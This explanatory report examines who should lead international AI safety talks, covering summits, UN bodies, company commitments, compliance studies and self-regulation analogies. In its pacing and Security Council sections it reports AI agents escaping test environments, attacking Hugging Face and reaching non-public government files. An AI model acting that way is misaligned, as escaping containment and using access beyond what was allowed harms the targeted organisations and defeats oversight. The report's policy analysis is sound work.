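# Who should lead international talks on AI safety: companies, governments and civil society

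## Where international AI safety talks take place and who takes part

In international talks on AI safety, governments, companies, researchers and campaigners discuss how to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. The harm could be deliberate, as when someone uses an AI system to help design a biological weapon, or accidental, as when a system acts in ways that its developers did not intend and cannot stop. Most of the talks focus on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which only a few companies build.

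No single organisation runs international talks on AI safety. Governments have hosted a series of summits since 2023, G7 leaders discuss AI at their yearly meeting, and the United Nations has created a forum and a scientific panel on it. Executives from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attend nearly all the big meetings, sometimes at the same table as presidents and prime ministers. Their prominence has started an argument over whether companies, governments or civil society should lead.

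### The forums

The summits are the best known of these meetings. The United Kingdom convened the first at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. South Korea and the UK held the second in Seoul in May 2024, France the third in Paris in February 2025, and India the fourth in New Delhi in February 2026. The fifth will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), and the United Arab Emirates will host the next in 2028, according to Swissinfo. The host picks the theme and the guests. A summit cannot bind anyone, but it ends in a text that governments may sign. The signatories can differ even between texts from the same summit. At Seoul, ten countries and the European Union signed the leaders' declaration, and twenty-seven countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement the next day, according to the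 Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

At the Bletchley summit, only states and the EU were parties to the main text, the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). There were twenty-eight countries at the time, including China and the United States. On the second day, a smaller group met, made up of leaders from ten countries (not including China), the EU, and ten AI developers, counting Google and its subsidiary Google DeepMind separately. The chair's statement of that session, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), describes companies and governments together as the participants who reached its conclusions on how to test new models.

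The G7 is a group of seven rich democracies (the United States, Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom, France, Italy and Canada). The EU also attends its meetings. The presidency rotates each year, and the country that holds it decides which outsiders to invite. The leaders adopt joint declarations that are politically but not legally binding. For the June 2026 summit at Évian, France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral AI, Salesforce and several start-ups. The leaders discussed regulation and AI infrastructure with technology executives over a working lunch. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) calls the invitation unprecedented.

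The UN's own forum is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly, to which all 193 member states belong, set it up by consensus in August 2025 in its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, does not cover military uses of AI, and makes no rules. Two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards. All 193 states were entitled to attend the first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page reports that 163 countries sent delegations, fewer than the 193 given in some accounts. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that more than 3,000 people attended in total, from governments and over 1,000 other organisations.

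The co-chairs of the second session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, have a harder task. They must consult governments and try to reach "common understandings" on priorities for international AI governance. Those would feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 UN agreement on digital cooperation that led to the Dialogue. As part of that review, the General Assembly is due to consider whether the Dialogue should continue.

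The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in the same resolution. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity and write a yearly report that draws together existing research without prescribing policy. The Secretary-General proposes the members and the Assembly appoints them. IT-Online reported more than 2,600 candidates for the first panel. The Assembly barred UN employees, but not company employees, from serving. Every candidate must disclose financial and professional interests, and no more than two members may share an affiliation.

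The UN Security Council is the only one of these bodies whose decisions can bind states. Five of its fifteen members are permanent and hold a veto. So far its meetings on AI have been briefings and debates. Britain chaired the first in July 2023, according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. France convened the most recent on 23 September 2026. Speakers included Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a co-founder of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the Scientific Panel. Before the meeting, a European diplomat quoted anonymously in The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings* said the main aim was to draw attention to the practical risks of AI systems escaping control.

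The newer AI for Good Global Commission goes further in mixing executives with heads of government. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecoms, launched it in July 2026 with about 44 members. Tanner and colleagues list among them the leaders of Rwanda, Estonia and Singapore and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic. The executives are members rather than invited guests, but safety is not the commission's main focus. Its declared priority is the 2.2 billion people who are still offline.

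### What a participant can be

A *voting member* takes part in the decision itself. Only states are members of the General Assembly and the Security Council. When a body works by consensus, as the General Assembly did when it founded the Dialogue, members don't vote, and membership mainly lets a state withhold its agreement until a proposal is changed.

A *negotiator* argues over the wording before anyone votes or signs. Negotiators are usually diplomats, but a government can also include scientists or company staff in its delegation. They then work under the government's instructions.

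An *observer* may attend and often speak, but has no say in the result. The UN reserves observer status in the strict sense for certain non-member states and organisations, and the Dialogue had a looser arrangement for others. According to eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, charities, universities and companies could attend if they were accredited, but people representing only themselves could not.

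A *briefer* informs the members and leaves the decision to them. Inviting one to speak in the Security Council takes a few seconds. In the United Nations transcript of the Council's September 2025 debate on AI, the president proposes that the outside speakers take part, hears no objection, and declares the matter decided. The members can therefore keep a briefer out, and the president has a good deal of influence over who is proposed.

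A *signatory* puts its name to a finished text. States sign declarations, while companies normally sign voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law obliges them to keep.

A *funder* pays for the meeting, or for other people to attend it. The General Assembly encouraged companies and foundations, as well as states, to support the Dialogue and the Panel, including by paying for delegates from developing countries to travel, provided that contributions are made public. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) estimates that the Geneva summit will cost about 6 million Swiss francs. In it, the Swiss government also promises that sponsors will have no influence on the agenda or the political outcome.

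One company can take on several of these roles within a few months. Between June and September 2026, Anthropic was on the guest list at Évian, had its co-founder Jack Clark on the AI for Good Global Commission, and sent Amodei to brief the Security Council.

### Multilateral, multistakeholder and civil society

In a *multilateral* process, states negotiate and decide. A *multistakeholder* process also includes companies, civil society, academics and technical experts, but the term doesn't specify whether they share in the decision. Nanjira Sambuli, a technology policy researcher, complained in the Carnegie Council's *Five Challenges with Multistakeholder Initiatives on AI* (2021) that organisers often fail to specify whether such an initiative is meant to advise or enforce. She added that only states have the authority to implement and enforce an outcome.

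The Global Dialogue is part multistakeholder and part multilateral. Companies and charities can speak in its plenary, but the co-chairs must reach the "common understandings" due in 2027 through consultations among governments, and other groups only contribute views for the co-chairs to take into account. Including every country gives the forum its legitimacy but also makes agreement on anything substantial harder. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) treats this tension as central to the Dialogue.

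*Civil society* means organised groups that are neither government nor business, such as trade unions, human rights groups, consumer associations and charities. Summit organisers apply the label loosely. The attendee list for Bletchley, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), has 46 names under "academia and civil society", against 40 companies and related organisations. But many of the 46 are universities, one is a British government funding agency, another was the research arm of the AI company Cohere, and none is a trade union. The 46 also include the Technology Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory in Abu Dhabi, which is listed among the companies in the participant list for Seoul, the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The Seoul list has nine academic and civil society names and eighteen industry names. The ratio did shift towards industry, but neither list gives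 a clean count of civil society in the narrower sense.

### What it would mean for companies to dominate

Critics often say that companies dominate the talks. Companies almost never have a vote, so the claim must be about some other kind of influence. A participant can have influence at four stages.

*Setting the agenda* means deciding which subjects get time and who is invited. The host does this at a summit or the G7. At the UN Dialogue, the co-chairs mostly do it, although the United Nations also invited "relevant stakeholders", along with member states, to apply to co-chair the thematic discussions.

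*Supplying the facts* means telling the other participants what AI systems can do, how they fail and how well their safeguards work. Companies know far more about their own systems than the officials who might regulate them, so they start with an advantage that economists call information asymmetry.

*Drafting the text* involves small choices of wording that can matter a lot. Saying that developers "should" test their models creates a much weaker expectation than saying they "must", and the definition of "frontier model" determines which companies are covered. Being consulted gives participants less influence than drafting. Civil society sent the largest share of the more than 1,500 written submissions made before the Geneva Dialogue, according to the Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, but the two co-chairs drafted the text.

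*Carrying out or checking what was agreed* happens after the talks end. Under the Bletchley statement on testing, developers are responsible for designing and running safety tests, and governments recognise a growing role in making sure that outsiders also evaluate the models. How much such a statement achieves depends heavily on who runs the tests and who sees the results.

An invented example shows how a company could influence every stage of the talks without having a vote. Suppose thirty governments plan to agree on when a developer must test a new model for its ability to help make biological weapons. Two months earlier, the head of a large AI company has lunch with the host country's leader and describes this danger vividly, so the host gives the subject a full day and drops a session on AI and jobs. At the meeting, the only detailed test results on the newest models come from that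 company, because nobody else has had access to the models. The diplomats have no definition ready for the capability threshold, the level of ability at which the duty to test begins, so they copy the one in the company's published safety policy. The governments unanimously approve a text under which each developer, including this company, tests its own models and reports the results once a year.

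Nothing in this story is improper, and the company may have been right about both the danger and the threshold. The governments could also have kept the session on jobs, paid for independent evaluation (testing by people who do not answer to the developer), written their own threshold or sent inspectors. The vote was the only stage in which the company had no part, and it had very little effect on what the text contained. Evidence of influence at one stage therefore does not show influence at the others. A photograph of executives at a leaders' table is some evidence that they had access and perhaps a hand in the agenda, but it is almost no evidence of who wrote the communiqué.

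### The question in dispute

Hardly anyone in this debate wants to exclude the companies. The states at Bletchley wrote that "all actors have a role to play" and named companies, civil society and academia alongside nations. The companies do not openly claim the right to decide. Altman told the Security Council that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" and that governments answerable to their people must shape them, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. At the same meeting, the British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that protecting the public could not be left to technology companies, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

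The speakers disagreed about what governments should do with that authority. France wanted an international framework to regulate the technology. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, told the Council that "you cannot govern technology you do not understand", according to The Business Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. He wanted international bodies to limit themselves to sharing best practice while each country builds up its own expertise.

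The dispute is over who decides and on what terms companies are heard. States could decide together, each state could decide for itself domestically, or companies could decide in practice if governments settle for voluntary commitments. The terms include when companies join the talks, whether they speak in public or in private, whether anyone can check what they say, and who else is present to contradict them.

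## The case for letting companies lead

Far fewer people want AI companies to lead the talks than want them to be heard. Leading would mean that companies write the safety rules and governments endorse, adjust or enforce them afterwards. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, argued for this on NBC's *Meet the Press* in May 2023. "There's no one in the government who can get it right," he said, but he thought the industry could get it roughly right and the government could then put a regulatory structure around the result.

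The most powerful backer of company leadership in 2026 has been the US government. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

The heads of the AI companies mostly ask for less than this. At the G7 summit in June, Altman said that society as a whole must shape the technology, "not just … the companies building the most capable systems", according to KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI and democracies to cooperate* (2026). OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* says the US government has capabilities that no company can replicate, such as access to classified intelligence. Amodei wants mandatory outside testing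 and an agency that can block dangerous models, much as the US aviation regulator can ground aircraft, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*.

The Frontier Model Forum takes a middle position, in which companies lead on technical standards but do not claim that governments should stay out. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded this industry body in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. Its members work out common safety practices and share information about threats and vulnerabilities.

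### Why companies might do it better

The case for letting companies lead starts with what they know about their own systems, including how a model behaves in training and what users try to do with it. Rules written without that knowledge can become outdated. For example, the EU's AI Act treats the amount of computing power used in training as one sign that a model may be dangerous. This measure became a poorer guide once developers learned to improve models by giving them more computing time to answer.

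Companies can also act faster than governments. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. In September 2026, he argued that because laws take time, companies "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards" while governments write laws, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

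A law normally applies only within the jurisdiction that passed it, but a developer can strengthen a safeguard for all its users at once. Companies can sometimes also make international commitments when their governments won't. The Chinese developer Zhipu agreed to the company safety commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit, while China did not join the ministerial statement from the same summit.

Finally, developers have to carry out any agreement, and if they think a rule is pointless, they may do only the minimum. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also claims that a careful company can improve its rivals, which he calls a "race to the top". When new recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Almost without fail, he writes, those companies then take more interest in the practice. The mechanism is plausible,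 but his only evidence for it is his own account.

Companies' knowledge and the need for their cooperation are good reasons to include them in the talks, but they don't establish who should decide how much risk is acceptable. Speed is a better argument for letting companies lead, since a rule that arrives after the danger is useless. But a company can also move fast under somebody else's orders. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disagreed but took the models offline within days, as KSAT reported.

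### What the companies have signed

Most of the record of company leadership comes from four arrangements. Governments hosted three of them, so "company-led" here means that companies define the danger, run the safeguards and choose most of the checks.

Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, along with Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu. More had joined by 7 February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and Longterm Wiki puts the total at 20, including Nvidia.

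In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024, archived by AGORA), each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable and explain what the company would do on reaching one. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the company would "not … develop or deploy a model or system at all". This is a strong promise, but the companies set the thresholds themselves, with input from their home governments "as appropriate", and no outside body checks compliance. Companies must explain "how, if at all" outsiders help assess compliance, so on a literal reading, a company could meet that requirement by saying that no outsiders do.

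In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable, because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face that summer without anyone asking them to. His three proposed steps were for each company to give outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's, for companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and for democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

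Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators. Altman agreed that frontier development needed pacing and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators on similar terms. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied "Dario is right" but made no commitments. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan.

By 15 October six employees of METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, had office space at Anthropic and access to its internal systems. Under the terms described in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR may object to these in public. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models are off limits. Other evaluators have less access, and those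 on the lowest of three tiers need Anthropic's approval to publish. Before this deal, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish. The companies also choose their own evaluators. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls the original commitment excellent but thinks the access granted so far falls short of it, mainly because the companies have intellectual property to protect.

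Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord with Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking. An internal team is to check that the monitoring works, an independent external auditor or evaluator is to check it again, and a committee of independent directors is to make sure problems get fixed.

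Under the Accord, the government does not appoint the auditor or prescribe a testing method, and the companies will meet regularly to set the standards themselves, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The auditor reports to the board committee, and the company does not have to publish the findings. The text allows that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Amodei sees the Accord's steps as similar to his own. But an auditor who visits to check a list of controls could see much less than METR's staff do.

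**The Paris Call.** President Macron brought together about fifty participants, in Paris and by video, on 9 November 2026. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026) lists the first signatories:

- the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway;
- executives of Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia;
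- four civil society organisations, namely LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and the French think tank Ifri.

The Call's list of first signatories does not support Macron's claim afterwards that he had secured "commitments from everyone", as translated in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026). The leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and the US Treasury secretary took part, according to dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken* (2026), but none of their countries was on the list. Google, Meta and xAI were not on it either. The Call remains open, so the list may grow.

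The Paris Call involves governments more than the other three arrangements do. Developers promise to disclose their systems' known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate the systems, and build in ways to shut them down. Governments promise to open confidential channels for whistleblowers and to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm. Everyone is to help build a common evaluation framework that draws on an existing international network for measuring advanced AI, and non-sensitive results will go into a public repository. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) sets out these terms in detail. But the Call has no sanctions or binding deadlines and gives no international authority the power to order a shutdown, according to Diario Huarpe's *OpenAI y Microsoft respaldan un pacto global para la regulación*.

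### Whether companies kept their promises

The arrangements from late 2026 are too new to judge. Earlier promises have a longer record, and it is mixed.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* by Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) most directly tests whether companies keep their promises. Sixteen companies had made eight promises to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024, including to test models before release and protect them from theft. The paper scores each company's public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on those promises. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over 50%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that would let a thief run a copy of the model, with an average of 17% and eleven of the sixteen scoring zero.

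This study gives a company that protects its weights well but says nothing about it the same zero as a company that does nothing, and there are decent reasons for not publishing security arrangements. The study therefore shows that outsiders couldn't tell whether companies had kept many of their promises, not that companies had broken half of them. Being unable to tell is still a serious problem when nobody can enforce the promises.

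The companies' safety frameworks are the obvious test of the Seoul commitments. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Most frameworks didn't set a numerical limit on the risk the company would tolerate, or specify the level of capability at which it would pause development. The researchers work at SaferAI, which campaigns for stricter risk management, and their standard was well above what the companies had promised. But thresholds are central to the Seoul text, so frameworks that are vague about them also fall short of the companies' own standard.

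Around the time of the Bletchley summit, four developers agreed to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. By late April 2024, three had not yet done so, according to a Politico report cited by Computer Weekly. In August 2025, *Time* reported that sixty British parliamentarians had accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro that March, weeks before publishing the safety documentation. Google maintained that it was meeting its commitments, and no one had the authority to settle the dispute.

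Anthropic's pause pledge is probably the most telling case, because the company has staked so much of its reputation on safety. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, it promised to pause training if its safety measures could not keep up with its models' abilities. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer hold back if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

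Anthropic defended the change publicly, arguing that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. It added that the science of measuring dangerous capabilities was less clear than it had hoped, that governments had not followed with regulation, and that one company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone. It replaced the old pledge with a promise to report publicly and regularly on risk, and it separated what it would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. OpenAI had added a comparable exception to its framework in April 2025, allowing it to relax safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without them.

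A unilateral pause might well achieve little. If so, that counts against company leadership, because even a willing company can't keep an expensive promise while its rivals are free to ignore it. Amodei seems to accept this. In his November essay he calls for legislation with compulsory risk assessments, audits and speed limits on AI that improves itself, and Mowshowitz quotes him as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

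The Seoul commitments did not prevent the change either. By signing them, Anthropic promised not to develop a model whose risks it could not keep below its threshold. But the commitments also allow that companies' approaches "may evolve", provided that they explain why in public, so a signatory can weaken its framework considerably and still claim to comply.

### Nuclear power and chemicals

Other industries have said, as AI companies do, that they can regulate themselves. Two in the United States tried it in the 1980s after terrible publicity, with very different results.

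US nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Every utility with a commercial reactor joined. INPO sends teams that include staff from other utilities to inspect and grade each plant roughly every two years. The grades are confidential, but INPO's president shows them to the assembled chief executives, so those with badly run plants are embarrassed in front of their peers. The grades also affect what a utility pays for insurance.

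Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the standard history of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), credits it with changing how the nuclear industry ran its plants. Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common sign of trouble, fell from several a year at a typical reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. INPO was not the only cause, since the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its rules in the same years and operators gained experience.

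Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much INPO's peer pressure depended on the regulator to make ignoring it costly. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In 1987 the Commission shut the plant down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed its criticisms on the utility's board, and the top executives left.

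The US chemical industry adopted its Responsible Care programme in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Members of the main trade association had to accept codes of practice on pollution, accidents and dealings with neighbours. They reported their own progress, and the programme had no explicit penalties for members that fell short.

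King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, reduced pollution. They used the toxic emissions that plants reported to the US government from 1987 to 1996, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and industry. Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members cut their emissions more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that some firms had joined to improve their reputation without doing what the programme required.

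A later study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), covered a longer period and found that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. But their companion study found that membership cut industrial accidents by more than half. One possible explanation is that an explosion costs the plant's owner a great deal, whereas legal emissions mostly harm other people. If so, self-regulation worked where companies already had their own reasons to prevent harm.

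### Whether AI meets the same conditions

INPO had three advantages that Responsible Care mostly lacked. The first was *shared liability*. The Price-Anderson Act, a federal law, requires all US reactor owners to help pay for a major accident at any one plant. After Three Mile Island, the owners also feared that another accident would close the whole industry. AI companies don't share liability in this way. A disaster might lead to regulation of all of them, and Amodei urges every developer to behave as if the Hugging Face attack "had happened to them". But they could just as easily gain customers from a rival's accident.

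*Sanctions* are weaker still. INPO could embarrass an executive before his peers and raise his company's insurance bill. The Seoul commitments, the Accord and the Paris Call include no penalty for a company that breaks its word, and the Frontier Model Forum controls nothing a developer needs to operate. A company that dislikes the standards can stay out, as Google, Meta and xAI did when the Paris Call opened.

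AI comes closer to meeting the condition of *a regulator in the background*. The chemical industry had a regulator too, so the existence of one can't be what made the difference. The nuclear regulator, however, could close a plant over the same failings that INPO was complaining about. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is somewhat similar. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the penalty for a violation can reach $1 million, which is small for companies of this size. Mowshowitz also notes that Anthropic wrote a separate framework for the law alongside its own policy, which he takes as a sign of how companies could treat such rules as paperwork. The order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline shows that the US government can impose far more serious consequences when it wants to. But that was a one-off decision about one company's models,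 and the Accord does not tie such powers to an auditor's findings.

Competition weakens the comparison with American utilities. In the 1980s, most of them had regional monopolies, so they lost no customers by letting engineers from another utility walk through their plants. AI developers compete for the same customers and staff, and they withhold some details of their models even from METR. Agreeing to slow down together could also break competition law, which is why Amodei says some forms of coordination "will require government support".

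## The case for governments deciding, jointly or each at home

AI companies that want to slow down together may need a government's permission, and they cannot stop a rival that refuses to join. Many politicians conclude that governments should make the main decisions. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that fundamental decisions on AI "must be taken by elected governments who serve working people", according to Hughes in *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. Claire Melamed of the UN Foundation, a charity that supports the UN's work, told Hindustan Times that elected governments should set priorities and pass laws, while companies and civil society advise them on the trade-offs.

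### Legal authority, elections and owners

The first argument for letting governments decide is that they can enforce safety rules. A rule achieves little if the most reckless developer can ignore it. Voluntary commitments cover only the companies that sign them, and those companies can usually withdraw. Unlike a rival developer, a government can bind a company that never agreed to a rule, because it can fine the company, stop its sales, seize its equipment or prosecute its managers.

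Because these powers are dangerous in the wrong hands, they should be held by people whom those affected by their decisions can remove. British voters can vote out a government they think takes too many risks with AI, but only OpenAI's owners and the foundation that controls it can vote on who sits on its board.

Third, a company owes its first duty to its owners. If a safeguard would delay a new model by six months and let a competitor overtake the company, the directors have to consider what that would cost investors. A minister may judge the same question badly, but the minister's job is to protect the public.

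This last step applies less fully to OpenAI and Anthropic, which are both Delaware public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects, so they have more freedom to put safety first than the directors of an ordinary company. But only shareholders can sue to enforce that balance, so a member of the public who thinks the directors got it wrong has no legal way to make them reconsider.

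If the three steps hold, governments should decide how much risk is acceptable, and companies should supply evidence. Governments can do this without knowing more about AI than the companies do, just as a judge can decide a medical negligence case after hearing from doctors. But governments need evidence they can trust.

The argument can support governments deciding either separately or together. Voters can remove their own government but not the officials of an international body, which favours deciding at home. But a model trained in California can harm Australians, who can't vote in American elections, and this favours deciding together.

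### Unaccountable, slow and racing governments

Many governments fail the second step. China and Russia, two of the five permanent members of the Security Council, do not let voters remove their leaders. But an agreement that excluded such governments would not cover China's AI developers, who make many of the world's most capable models. An agreement with an unelected government can still make sense, because that government can enforce the terms on its own territory. In 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and people everywhere benefited from the reduction in fallout, even though Soviet citizens could not vote their leaders out. However, being able to enforce rules at home does not give a government the right to set them for everyone else.

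Governments are also slow. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, observes that many of the UN's deliberative processes date from "an era of telegrams". In *Silicon Sovereigns*, Chesterman (2025) recalls a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, governments could control it easily, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they can see the harms, control has become difficult and expensive.

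Writing a law takes years, but regulators can use an existing one within days. After the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, on 10 March 2019, China grounded the aircraft the next day, the European Union the day after that, and the United States on 13 March. Their regulators could act because lawmakers had given them the power long before and left the technical judgement to them. A legislature could do the same for AI, provided that it passed the law before the emergency. The United States, where Boeing builds the plane, was among the last to ground it, but other countries could protect their passengers without waiting for it to act.

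The most serious objection is that governments are racing too. Trump told the General Assembly that the United States was leading China "by a lot" and would keep it that way, according to Arab News. Chesterman writes that states outside the European Union have been wary of new AI laws for fear of losing a competitive advantage or driving innovation elsewhere. If so, moving a decision from a company to its government may leave the pressure to hurry as strong as before, and the government also has an army. An agreement between the racing governments could relieve that pressure in a way that separate national rules could not. The objection therefore weakens the case for deciding at home more than the case for deciding jointly, although the same rivalry makes joint decisions hard to reach.

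### The Security Council session of 23 September 2026

These disagreements came into the open in September 2026, when the Security Council met on AI under France's presidency, with Foreign Minister Jean-Noël Barrot in the chair. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the Council had discussed AI before, but this was its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control. France argued that the subject belonged before the Council because AI gives more people access to cyber, biological and chemical expertise that they could use for harm.

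The delegates had recent incidents in mind. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* that OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environments in July and broke into Hugging Face, whose investigators counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. While the Council was meeting, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters that another OpenAI agent had entered a government health statistics site in June and reached non-public files.

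Four people briefed the Council before its members spoke. Yoshua Bengio went first and asked for the most. According to the text he published, *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he wanted:

- developers to show independent experts that a system is safe to train, and again that it is safe to deploy;
- governments to license frontier AI, as they do medicine, aviation and nuclear energy, and to require liability insurance;
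- a common definition of an AI incident and a shared system for reporting incidents;
- international agreements to back technical work on AI that is safe by design.

Bengio also disputed the companies' claim that competition prevents them from slowing down. "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can," he said, but added that nobody should count on them to do so. He acknowledged that many people suspect the companies' warnings are a marketing stunt, but said that independent experts had confirmed the dangerous behaviour.

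Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring the capabilities and risks of frontier models. He also wanted fast, accurate incident reporting and secure channels for governments, critical infrastructure operators and technical experts to warn each other of new threats. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), he said companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can align it with human intentions, monitor it and keep it safe.

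Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the Security Council by video that states should start with narrow agreements they can all support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He said they should also build ways to evaluate frontier models and verify that others keep their commitments. He called for common global standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, with a system for states to notify each other of incidents that affect global security. He promised that Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary to make each release safe, but said the problem was bigger than any one company, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026).

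Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, also speaking by video, worried less about powerful AI itself than about unequal access to it, which could give attackers stronger AI than defenders or put a few companies or countries far ahead of the rest. Xinhua reports that he suggested making companies share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an AI agent did. He warned against science-fiction imagery and called for wider use of open-source models. Hugging Face hosts such models and would gain from their wider use, but he also had an example from July, when, according to The Indian Express, the company used a Chinese model to defend itself because comparable American tools had more restrictions.

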